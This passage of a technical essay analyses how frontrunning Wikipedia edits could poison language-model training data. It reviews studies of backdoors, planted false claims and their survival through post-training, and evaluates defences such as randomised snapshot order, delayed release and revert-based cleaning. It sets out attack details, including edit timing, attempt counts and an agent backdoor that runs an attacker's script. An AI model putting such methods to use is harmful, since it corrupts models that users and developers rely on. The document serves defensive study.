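A builder who combines a Wikipedia snapshot with Common Crawl gets some articles more than once, and how many depends on how the builder removes duplicates. OpenAI looked for near-identical documents within and across GPT-3's sources, which should have caught many copied articles. *Olmo 3* describes removing duplicates among web pages, but the team took Wikipedia from Dolma as a separate source, so the same article could appear in the mix twice.

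The Olmo team removed duplicates in three steps, each of which affects a vandalised copy differently. If Common Crawl contains nineteen identical clean copies of an article and one with a vandal's sentence in the middle, the first step removes exact duplicates and leaves one clean copy and the vandalised one, raising the vandalised share from 5% to 50%.

The second step looks for near-duplicate documents and keeps the one with the latest crawl date, so a vandalised copy survives if it was crawled last. Because this step ran separately on 32 parts of the data, the clean and vandalised copies both survive if they are in different parts.

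In the third step, a program searches for passages of at least 500 bytes that occur more than once and removes the extra copies, always keeping at least one. It also removes short pieces of text between two removed passages. If it cuts the text on both sides of the vandal's sentence, it removes that sentence too, even though nobody has identified it as false.

Removing duplicates from the rest of a corpus also raises Wikipedia's share of it. RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, has 24 billion Wikipedia tokens out of 1.2 trillion, according to the figures in *SlimPajama-DC* (2023). SlimPajama, its cleaned and deduplicated version, still has 24 billion, but out of 637 billion. Wikipedia's share rose from 2% to 3.8%, mainly because the largest block of web text shrank by more than half.

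### Questions written from Wikipedia

Developers increasingly use one model to write training text for another, often starting from Wikipedia. The Olmo team considered small sources like Wikipedia more useful in midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data. For this stage, they had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages.

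These texts supplied 3 billion of the roughly 100 billion tokens in midtraining, or 3%, the same weight that OpenAI gave Wikipedia in GPT-3. That is also more than the 2.51 billion tokens of encyclopedia text in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. In a test run, a dataset of this kind improved scores on a group of question-answering tasks by nearly two points, mostly in reading comprehension.

The answer to a question about a vandalised passage will probably repeat the vandal's claim, since the model that writes it has to rely on the passage. The claim then enters the new model's training data as a direct answer, possibly in different words from the original edit. About two thirds of planted claims survived paraphrasing, a similar step, in a test by Graf and colleagues. The midtraining data has 16.3 million of these question-and-answer documents, more than two for every encyclopedia document in the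 pool, so an article that the builders left out of pretraining could still reach the model this way. A single false sentence gets through only if it is in one of the chosen passages and the question is about it.

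## What a poisoned article could do to a model

No published study appears to have trained a language model on a Wikipedia snapshot that contains frontrun edits. Carlini and colleagues set aside the question of how poisoning affects a model because hundreds of papers had already addressed it. The only model they trained on poisoned data was the image model in their split-view test. The effect of a bad edit on a language model has to be inferred from experiments in which researchers added the poison to the training text themselves.

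These experiments cover two kinds of poison, backdoors and planted false claims. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary tests rarely reveal it. A planted false claim needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about its subject. Either kind has to persist through post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers, and often continues with training it to prefer the better of two answers.

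### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models are safer, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, more than almost any attacker could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of simple backdoors depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage.

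The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text, and ran every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

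Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. The researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model trained on the usual amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest model.

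Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean text they train on. That text probably also does little to undo the backdoor, since it doesn't contain the trigger.

The figure of 250 applies to making a model produce gibberish. In another experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, regardless of their share of the data. But when every example in a batch was poisoned, the researchers needed about four batches, or some 4,000 examples, to plant the backdoor firmly. They found that packing poisoned examples densely wastes some of them, so fewer would probably be enough if they were scattered through the data.

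*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models whose training data deliberately included harmless language-switching triggers, so that researchers could study them. It reports that the model with 1.5 billion parameters switched to French in 91.2% of tests and to German in 89.6%, although the triggers made up only about 0.00003% of its training tokens.

Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest commercial models. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a first answer in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's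 script.

With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, and a type of ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the figure was 10.5%. The researchers then tested the rare string with only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that reliably planted gibberish in the other study, and the figure fell to 1.4% in a single run. The two studies measured success differently, and Hu and colleagues measured it after post-training, but 250 documents is clearly not a general threshold.

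### What post-training removes

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison from pretraining outlasts post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens replaced by poison. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. They then post-trained the models on clean data in the ordinary way, with instruction tuning followed by preference training.

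| Attack | Intended behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Persisted, and above 1 billion parameters leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
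| Belief manipulation | Favour a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

The 0.1% dose is a round number that doesn't come from the Wikipedia estimate, although Zhang and colleagues cited that estimate to defend the dose as realistic. Souly and colleagues repeat the 0.27% figure from Zhang and colleagues, which is about thirty times too high.

The gibberish attack also worked at much lower doses. It clearly persisted when a million tokens, or 0.001% of the total, were poisoned, but not when 100,000 were. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. Their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so those doses were about 420,000 and 168,000 tokens. The two studies therefore found roughly the same threshold for gibberish, although Souly and colleagues measured it before post-training and the other study measured it after.

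In Souly and colleagues' own test of persistence, by contrast, the backdoor slowly weakened when they trained the language-switching Pythia model further on clean text. Simulated post-training on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English reduced it almost to zero. These examples taught nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know what an attacker had planted could not choose them so well. The result therefore probably overstates how much ordinary post-training weakens a backdoor.

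*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication of the gibberish and context-extraction attacks, but it measured them without any safety tuning, so it does not settle whether they survive it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the agents rarely issued the command straight after pretraining because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The backdoor began to work once instruction tuning taught them that format. Later stages of post-training lowered its success rate only modestly, and the rate rose with model size.

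### False claims

A bad edit to an encyclopedia is more likely to contain a false claim than a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested the closest equivalent by writing short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, at about 40 tokens per parameter. Forty of these texts supplied between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. On 20 new comparisons, they measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

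The table shows how many percentage points the poison added compared with a clean model of the same size. The token counts are calculated from the length of training.

| Parameters | Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
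| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the shift was clear and levelled off at about 20 points. It seems to depend more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share of the training data. About 260,000 to 284,000 poisoned tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points and the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, although the larger one trained on eleven times as much clean text. At 2.6 to 2.8 million tokens, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The pattern isn't exact, since 600,000 tokens moved a 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while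 520,000 moved the largest by only 11.2. Still, it suggests that the fixed-number result may extend to false claims, as long as nobody tunes the model afterwards.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and removed more of it in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in the largest models is hard to distinguish from noise, because the tests used only 20 comparisons per pair of companies and clean models of different sizes varied by up to 5 points. Poison written as plain text, without labels such as "User" or "Q:", is the closest to encyclopedia prose. At the highest dose, it shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 points after.

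This is at odds with Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted beliefs persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of poisoned text doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used about a million poisoned tokens for each of 100 comparisons, half between products and half about facts, such as whether Texas is larger than California. Graf and colleagues used up to 52 million for one comparison. The two studies also differed in their post-training data and in how they measured the bias, and either could be the reason. Whether a false claim from pretraining usually lasts into the finished assistant is still unknown.

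### Cleaning and rewriting

Zhang and colleagues thought that a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a model assigns very low probability, might catch gibberish during cleaning, but that false claims in fluent English would pass most filters. They also noted that OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity; developers may check a source less when they trust it.

Graf and colleagues tested paraphrasing on the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues had used. For each attack, they planted poison in 257 to 310 web documents, split the documents into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia sentences.

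The false claims survived paraphrasing in 65.3% of the documents. The gibberish poison survived in 1.2%, and the poison that teaches a model to repeat its prompt in 1.0%. Harmful answers meant for a jailbreak survived in 70.0%, but their trigger survived in only 6.7%, and the backdoor doesn't work without it. Paraphrasing might not remove the ordinary file paths that Hu and colleagues used as triggers, though nobody seems to have tested this. A model builder may also see little point in paraphrasing Wikipedia, since the paraphrases are meant to imitate its style.

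### What 250 poisoned pages would take

English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, so 250 of them are about 0.004%. If 6.5% of bad edits get into a snapshot, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages has to make

250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,800 attempts.

The number would be about 1,250 if the success rate were 20%, a rate that the revert data from 2021 and 2022 would also support. It would be about 6,000 for a builder who leaves out a third of the articles, as the Olmo 3 team did.

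Editors would probably notice 3,800 attempts of this kind. A snapshot took a day in 2022, and an attacker who made all the attempts in that time would have to make one every 22 seconds. Rate limits and blocks would probably stop a single account long before it finished. English Wikipedia receives many times that number of edits a day, so the attempts might not stand out in the total, but they would stand out because of their content.

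Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were more than two and a half times as long as the average English Wikipedia article, and most of each was gibberish. An attacker who copied that design would have to add pages of random characters to thousands of articles, and anti-vandalism bots undo such edits within seconds. The 6.5% rate was calculated from how long reverted edits of every kind stay up, so it is far too high for this kind. All the edits would also contain the same trigger, so an editor who came across it twice could search the site for the rest.

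A single false claim is harder to spot, but the threshold of 250 was never measured for false claims. Wikipedia's organisation would also make it hard for an attacker to expose a model to the same claim hundreds of times. A fact about a company or a river usually belongs in one article or a handful, and the same sentence in 250 unrelated articles would look like spam.

Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated a rule linking the trigger to the command. In the largest model, it had a success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for simulated conversations, the format that Zhang and colleagues used. So a backdoor doesn't need text that looks like a chat log. But the documents were written as changelogs, forum answers and technical manuals, and a sentence about which command to run for which file path would be out of place in nearly any encyclopedia article.

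### What repetition adds

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about three passes through Wikipedia. If three passes over one page had the same effect as one pass over three different pages, an attacker would need 84 poisoned pages, and about 1,300 attempts, to match the effect of 250 pages. Nobody appears to have tested whether this holds for backdoors.

A model that trains three times on one poisoned article may not learn a backdoor that works on other text, because it can memorize the article without learning that the trigger matters elsewhere. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents shared only the trigger, with different ordinary text before it and different gibberish after it. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles because they wanted the backdoor to carry over to new situations.

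On the other hand, Graf and colleagues' models learned a preference from only 40 texts per pair of companies. Each text was about 50 tokens long, so at the lowest dose the model with 1.3 billion parameters must have trained on each one about 260 times. Its answers to new comparisons moved by 11 points before instruction tuning, so heavy repetition of a few short texts can evidently teach something more general than the texts. But at the same dose the smallest model trained on each text about 13 times, or some 500 exposures in all, and moved by only 3 points. A model whose builder repeats a snapshot three times would see one vandalised article only three times.

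Counts of distinct poisoned documents can understate how much poisoned text a model trains on. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a method that makes a model learn a secret response without the secret ever appearing in its training text. The researchers computed just 64 samples for each secret, in tests on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they inserted those samples into the training data repeatedly.

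None of these experiments tests a false claim about a subject that hardly any other text mentions, where a single edit might matter most. Many pages say how Texas compares with California, and they would contradict a false claim about it. Hardly any text would contradict an invented detail about a minor fortress. A few exposures might be enough for a model to repeat that detail, or they might have no effect. Graf and colleagues' method could measure this by using one invented fact instead of a preference between companies, and one to ten copies instead of thousands.

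## Random order and delayed release of snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways for the curator to keep bad edits out of the published snapshot. The curator can copy the articles in random order over a long run, or hold the finished copy for a while before release so that late reverts can still correct it. Both increase the time that a bad edit has to stay up. In 2022, an attacker who could predict the snapshot time t_i needed the edit to stay up for an hour at most. If the required time exceeds the revert delay, the edit fails.

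Most research on data poisoning measures an attack by how many training examples it corrupts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes also measuring an attack's earliness (how far in advance it began) and duration (how long it lasted). Frontrunning takes little effort because its duration can be so short.

### Copying articles in random order

Suppose a run lasts W hours and the curator copies each article at a uniformly random moment during the run. The attacker knows when the run starts but not when a worker will copy a given article. The best time to edit is then the start of the run, because an earlier edit gives editors extra time to find it before any copying begins, and a later one may come after the article has been copied.

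Let L be the revert delay. An edit made at the start is live for the first L hours, so it gets into the snapshot if the copy time falls within them. The chance of that is L/W if L is shorter than the run, and 1 if L is longer. Averaged over all bad edits, the chance is

E[min(L, W)] / W,

where E stands for the average and min(L, W) is the smaller of the two times. In a 24-hour run, an edit that lasts nine minutes will rarely get in, while one that lasts three days is certain to. Random order therefore works well against edits that editors revert quickly, which are the ones that need good timing. It does nothing about the slow ones.

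Carlini and colleagues use their average delay of 2.5 hours and a run of 24 hours. Random order would then leave 2.5/24, or 10.4%, of articles exposed and protect the other 89.6% (the paper gives 89.5%). English Wikipedia's runs already took nearly a day in 2022, so almost all of this protection would come from changing the order rather than lengthening the run.

Using the average delay is correct if no delay is longer than the run, because min(L, W) is then always L. But about 10% of reverts took more than a day. Counting each of those as 24 hours gives an average of at least 159 minutes and a chance of at least 11%. The chance could be as high as 33% on the same figures, and a smooth curve through them gives about 15%, so a fairer estimate of the protection is about 85%.

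Stretching the run from a day to a week only roughly halves the chance, from about 15% to about 8%, if delays beyond one day follow the same power law as shorter ones. Most of the remaining chance comes from edits that stay up for days.

### Why the defended figure is higher than 6.5%

The paper estimates that 10.5% of bad edits would get past the defence, and that 6.5% would get through without it. The two figures come from different calculations, so the difference between them doesn't show that random order makes things worse.

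The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, based on the worst case within each article's possible copy times. The 10.5% is the average chance, without that worst-case assumption, for an edit whose author knows when the run starts.

With the same revert figures for both cases, about 15% of bad edits get in under random order over 24 hours. Without random order, 32% of bad edits made an hour before copying get in, as do about half of those made five minutes before. Random order therefore roughly halves the attacker's success rate, or cuts it by about two thirds if the attacker would otherwise have timed the edits very well. This gain is much smaller than "89.5% protection" suggests.

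### Holding the copy before release

In the second defence, the curator copies an article at t_i, holds it for a period T, applies any reverts that trusted editors make during that time, and then publishes it. Carlini and colleagues at one point call this freezing edits, but people can still edit the live page.

Take the vandal who changes an article at 10:00, the program that reads it at 10:04 and the volunteer who reverts the change at 10:09. With a hold of one day, the curator still has the copy when the revert comes, and can correct it. The published snapshot contains the vandal's text only if the revert takes longer than a day and four minutes. In general, an edit made at e_i gets through if

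L > (t_i − e_i) + T.

Random order makes the snapshot time t_i hard to predict. When snapshots are held for T = one day before release, even an accurate prediction of t_i gains the attacker almost nothing, because it hardly matters whether t_i − e_i is five minutes or an hour.

Carlini and colleagues consider the hold the more comprehensive defence. They calculate that giving editors one day instead of five minutes to revert bad edits would raise the share they catch from 50% to 90%, cutting the remaining vandalism to a fifth. This assumes an attacker who edits five minutes before the copy. If the attacker has to edit an hour early, the hold would cut the share of bad edits that get through from 32% to about 10%, or roughly a third of what it was.

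The table applies the revert figures from 2021 and 2022 to several versions of the two defences. The results for periods longer than a day again rely on the assumption that the power law continues.

| Defence | When the attacker edits | Share of bad edits in the published snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes before copying | 50% |
| None | 1 hour before copying | 32% |
| Random order over 24 hours | Start of the run | 15% |
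| Random order over 7 days | Start of the run | 8% |
| One-day hold | 1 hour before copying | 10% |
| Seven-day hold | 1 hour before copying | 6% |
| Random order over 24 hours and one-day hold | Start of the run | 9% |

A one-day hold works better than random order over a day, and adding random order to the hold gains only about one percentage point.

### Whose changes may count

During the hold, the curator can't accept changes from everyone. Otherwise, an attacker could make the bad edit shortly before the release, and the hold would only move the deadline from t_i to t_i + T.

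Accepting reverts from everyone, but no new text, would not solve this. A revert restores an earlier version of a page, which may itself be vandalised. Someone could revert a clean article to last month's vandalism, or undo a correction made an hour before the page is copied. Because of this risk of selective deletion or reversion, Carlini and colleagues would apply only changes from trusted moderators.

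"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" does not say whose reverts a curator should trust, and the choice affects how well the defence works. The 90% figure includes every revert. Suppose the curator trusts the people and bots who make 70% of reverts, and an attacker edits a page five minutes before it is copied. Editors revert half of such edits before the copy, which keeps them out of the snapshot whether or not the curator trusts those editors. Editors revert another 40% within the next day, but the curator applies only 70% of those reverts, which removes another 28% of the bad edits. The defence then catches 78% of bad edits instead of 90%, so more than twice as many get through.

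### What the defences would cost

Holding a snapshot before release makes it only slightly older. The Foundation now makes one run a month, so the text is already up to a month old by the time the next snapshot replaces it. A week's hold would fit between two runs.

Correcting the copies is harder. Suppose a page is copied at 10:04 with vandalism in it. A newcomer adds a paragraph at 10:06, and a trusted editor removes the vandalism at 10:09 but keeps the paragraph. If the curator takes the whole 10:09 version, it includes the newcomer's unreviewed text, which an attacker could exploit. If the curator applies only the trusted editor's change, software has to merge it into the older text, which can fail where edits overlap. The simplest rule is to go back to the last version before the bad edit, but this loses any good edits made between then and t_i.

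In the older snapshot system, engineers could hold a run between its two stages and replace revisions in the stub files before the second stage adds their text. The newer exports come from a table of all revisions, which should make later reverts easy to look up. But their articles probably share one cut-off, so shuffling the order would achieve nothing. The nearest equivalent would be for the Foundation to choose the cut-off at random within a period of length W and keep it secret. Each edit would have the same chance of being captured as before, E[min(L, W)]/W, but all of an attacker's edits would depend on the same random cut-off.

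Random order would be awkward in the older system because each worker reads consecutive article IDs and writes them to a file in that order. Engineers could instead divide the IDs into many small blocks and shuffle the blocks, which would leave most of the existing process unchanged. They would also have to keep the order secret during the run, because anyone who could see from the Foundation's progress reports which blocks remained near the end could predict much more closely when those articles would be copied.

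A longer run would also make the snapshot less consistent. On Wikimedia Phabricator, an engineer discussing an apparent fault in a snapshot explained that the 27 parts of the stub stage run at once and may reflect different data, and that weeding out the differences "would be prohibitively slow". Two articles picked at random are copied on average a third of the run apart, which is about 8 hours in a 24-hour run and 56 hours in a week-long run. Copying in random order instead of ID order doesn't change this average. If an editor moved a paragraph from one article to another between the times the two were copied, the snapshot could contain it twice or leave it out. This probably matters less to someone training a language model than to a researcher who studies links between articles.

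### What still gets through

Random order is weaker against an attacker who keeps restoring the bad text, because the chance of capturing it depends on the total time it is live during the run. Ten edits that last nine minutes each keep it live for 90 minutes, which raises the chance in a 24-hour run from 0.6% to about 6%. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their 89.5% figure assumes nobody uses extra accounts to do this. Repetition helps the attacker little against a hold, because the curator ignores untrusted edits made after t_i. In either case, editors who saw the same text return would soon block the accounts or protect the page.

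Both defences are weaker where reverts are slow, as on quiet articles and in languages with few moderators. Random order also helps less on small wikis because their snapshot runs are short. If a run takes only twenty minutes, an attacker still has a roughly 40% to 60% chance of success, even with English Wikipedia's revert delays. The curator would have to stretch the run to many hours for random order to matter. Delaying release works for runs of any length, but only if somebody reviews the articles during the delay.

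Neither defence stops an edit that reviewers consider legitimate. In Magnus's 2007 test, editors corrected at most half of the invented claims within 48 hours, so a two-day hold would have let the rest through. Carlini and colleagues also worry about gradual changes that look valid to a human reviewer and affect only what a machine learns. They conclude that any dataset people keep editing faces this risk, and that timing defences alone can't remove it.

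### The disclosure and what followed

Carlini and colleagues sent their analysis and recommended defences to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the weakness before publication. The paper does not report that the Foundation agreed to change anything. It does name six image datasets whose maintainers had, by the time it was published, added hashes to guard against split-view poisoning.

Governments have since endorsed both timing defences. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance written jointly with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. It advises collectors "such as Wikipedia" to randomize the order of snapshots or freeze the content for review before release, and welcomes any other reasonable method of making attackers hold the data for longer. *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement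 by the American agency CISA, encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt the guidance. The guidance is not binding, so the Foundation is free to ignore it. It also says that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia, which presents a low estimate as a maximum.

The Wikimedia Foundation does not appear to have said publicly whether it has adopted either defence. Neither the January 2026 decision on Wikimedia Phabricator nor the Foundation's download page, as of August 2026, mentions random order or a review period. The public record is incomplete, since at least one subtask of the Phabricator task on the new exports is closed to the public.

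Outsiders could look for signs of both defences in the snapshots. If the curator had shuffled the articles, the clear sawtooth boundary between included and missing edits would disappear. With a hold, the published file would lack edits that were live when their articles were copied but that a trusted editor reverted within the next day.

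## Checking and cleaning a snapshot with the revision history

Model builders can check a snapshot themselves, without waiting for the Foundation to change how it makes snapshots. Wikipedia publishes every revision of an article, including the ones that undo earlier edits, so a builder can see whether the text in a snapshot lasted. This works like the delayed release that Carlini and colleagues proposed, except that the builder does the check after the snapshot is published and can use revisions made months later.

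### Identity reverts

MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, computes a short code called a checksum from the full text of each revision and stores it. Two revisions with the same text have the same checksum, and two with different texts almost never do. If a later revision has the same checksum as an earlier one, somebody has restored the old page and undone every edit in between. Researchers call this an identity revert.

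The Python library mwreverts finds identity reverts by reading the checksums of an article's revisions in order. Its documentation gives the example of four revisions with the checksums aaa, bbb, aaa and ccc, where revision 3 reverts revision 2 and restores revision 1. The method doesn't need the page text, so it works on the stub files. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* used the library on the stub files of seven large Wikipedias.

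To clean a snapshot, a builder takes each article in turn and follows four steps.

1. Find which revision of the article the snapshot contains.
2. List the checksums of the revisions before it and of those saved in the N days after the copy.
3. Look for a later revision that matches an earlier one, with the snapshot's revision in between.
4. If there is a match, and nobody soon undid the later revision, replace the snapshot's text with the earlier version.

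In symbols, r is the revision in the snapshot, t is the copy time, c is a checksum and e is the time at which somebody saved a revision. The builder looks for an earlier revision q and a later revision s such that

c_q = c_s ≠ c_r and e_s ≤ t + N.

The snapshot's date is accurate enough to use as t if N is a week or more. The invented article below has five revisions, and the snapshot program copied it at 10:04 on 1 June.

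| Revision | Saved | Checksum | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 May, 08:00 | aaa | An editor expands the article |
| 2 | 30 May, 15:00 | bbb | A newcomer adds a paragraph with a source |
| 3 | 1 June, 10:00 | ccc | A vandal changes a date |
| 4 | 1 June, 10:09 | bbb | A volunteer reverts the vandal |
| 5 | 3 June, 18:00 | ddd | An editor adds a photograph |

The snapshot contains revision 3, the vandal's edit. The volunteer saved revision 4 nine minutes later, and its checksum matches that of revision 2, so it restored the earlier text. Revision 5 adds to the restored text, which suggests that editors accepted the revert. The builder therefore uses revision 2, which includes the newcomer's paragraph and the correct date.

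### Other rules for choosing a revision

A builder could also choose a version by its age, how long it stayed live, whether an editor had approved it, or a machine-learning score. These rules would result in different text for the invented article.

| Rule | Text chosen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the text if editors reverted it within 7 days after the copy | Revision 2 | Misses bad edits that nobody reverts |
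| Latest revision at least 7 days old | Revision 1 | Somebody who knows the rule can time an edit to a week earlier |
| Latest version that stayed live for 7 days | Revision 1 | Gives very old text for busy articles |
| Latest approved version | Revision 1 or 2 | Only some wikis approve versions |
| Reject revisions with a high revert-risk score | Revision 2, if revision 3 scores high | Rejects many good edits |

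A minimum age gives the builder the article as it stood a week before the copy, and that version can still contain vandalism. If the cutoff fell at 10:04 on 25 May, the builder would take a vandal's edit that was live then, even if a volunteer reverted it at 10:09. The rule protects a builder only as long as outsiders don't know the age it uses, though a builder can easily keep that secret.

Requiring a version to stay live for seven days is stricter, because a bad edit would have to last the whole week. Revision 1 was live for 28 days and revision 2 for 43 hours, so the builder loses the newcomer's paragraph, which a one-day minimum would keep. Articles on current events may change several times a day, so the latest version that lasted a week could be years old.

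On some wikis, such as German Wikipedia, experienced editors check changes, and readers who aren't logged in normally see the latest checked version. Someone building a training set could use that version instead of the newest one. In the example, this would be revision 2 if somebody had checked the newcomer's paragraph by 1 June, and revision 1 otherwise. Reviewers mainly look for obvious vandalism, so they could still approve a plausible false date.

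Builders can also combine reverts and scores. Those who can't wait a week could use the scores for edits made in the last day before the copy, and check later reverts for all other edits once they are available.

### Reverts that checksums miss, and reverts that never happened

*Wiki-Reliability* (2021) cites earlier research in which matching checksums detected 94% of reverts. Some of the others are what *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) calls distant reverts, in which an editor exactly reverses an earlier edit after other people have changed the page. If a vandal changes a date, a second editor fixes a comma, and a third restores the date but keeps the comma fix, no two versions of the page are identical. The longer a false claim stays up, the more other edits the article has probably received, so checksums probably miss slow corrections more often than quick ones.

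The revert figures from 2021 and 2022 allow an estimate of how much the filter would help. Without it, about 32% of bad edits made an hour before copying get into the snapshot. If the builder looks at the following week and checksums find 94% of the reverts, about 7% of these edits remain. Looking at a month only reduces this to about 6%, assuming again that the slowest reverts follow a power law. These figures are for ordinary vandalism, and more of the plausible false claims that editors often miss would remain.

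Checksums can also mark good text as reverted. Suppose a vandal blanked an article in 2019 and another blanks it again two days after the snapshot. All empty pages have the same checksum, so the second vandal seems to have restored the 2019 version and undone every edit in between. The filter would then replace a good article with an empty page. Checking that the later revision lasted prevents this, because a volunteer will soon undo the blanking. It also stops an attacker from using a short-lived revert after the snapshot to make builders discard a good version. *mw.lib.reverts*, another Python module, limits the damage by searching across at most 15 revisions by default.

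Edit wars, in which editors keep undoing each other's changes, are harder to handle. If two editors alternate between versions A and B, the method finds that both were reverted, and the checksums don't show which is right. A comment in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate Time to Revert data in the datalake* recommends leaving out reverts that somebody else reverted, because it is hard to tell who was acting in good faith. A builder could go back to the last version before the dispute, but would lose any good edits made during it.

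Outside edit wars, a volunteer may still revert a good edit by mistake or because a newcomer forgot to cite a source. The filter then removes a true sentence, which has little effect on a model trained on millions of other articles. Builders can therefore accept many more false alarms than patrollers can, since a patroller's mistake may drive away a new volunteer.

### Ready-made revert flags

Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* describes a public history of edits since 2001 that already marks reverting and reverted revisions, so builders don't have to match the checksums themselves. *Wiki-Reliability* used the same kind of flag from the Wikimedia Foundation's monthly history table.

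The flags contain errors. According to the same comment on Wikimedia Phabricator, moving or protecting a page adds a revision with unchanged text, which the software wrongly counts as a revert. In one case, two revisions of a page had no checksum, one because an administrator had deleted it and the other apparently because the monthly data had only partly included it. The software treated the two blanks as a match and marked all edits to the page over three months as reverted, so a builder should ignore missing checksums.

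The reverts identified by the flags also took much longer than those Carlini and colleagues found by searching edit comments. xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 467 million reverted revisions across all the Foundation's wikis. Of these, 55% were undone within 48 hours, 62% within a week and 70% within 30 days, and 13% took more than a year.

These figures don't mean that vandalism usually stays up that long. If an editor restores a three-year-old version of a page, the flags count every revision since then as reverted, including the good ones. The data also cover many small Wiktionary dictionaries, where more than 95% of reverted revisions were undone in a later month. In the English data, more than a million of these later-month reverts fall on 1 April 2026, over three times as many as on any other day. That was the day after the table's last month ended, so the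 peak probably comes from incomplete records like those in the three-month case.

Since 2020, MediaWiki has tagged edits that were later reverted, so analysts can find reverts with either the tags or the checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. In a small sample, the staff member who reported the checksum errors found no real reverts that the tags had missed. But MediaWiki limits how many reverted revisions it lists for one revert, so the list may be incomplete when a revert undoes a long series of edits.

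A builder should also check whether a table includes late reverts. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike*, the Foundation's newer daily history table was designed to find only reverts made within 48 hours of an edit, which leaves out 10% to 50% of reverts, depending on the wiki. The monthly table has no such limit.

### How well the scores predict reverts

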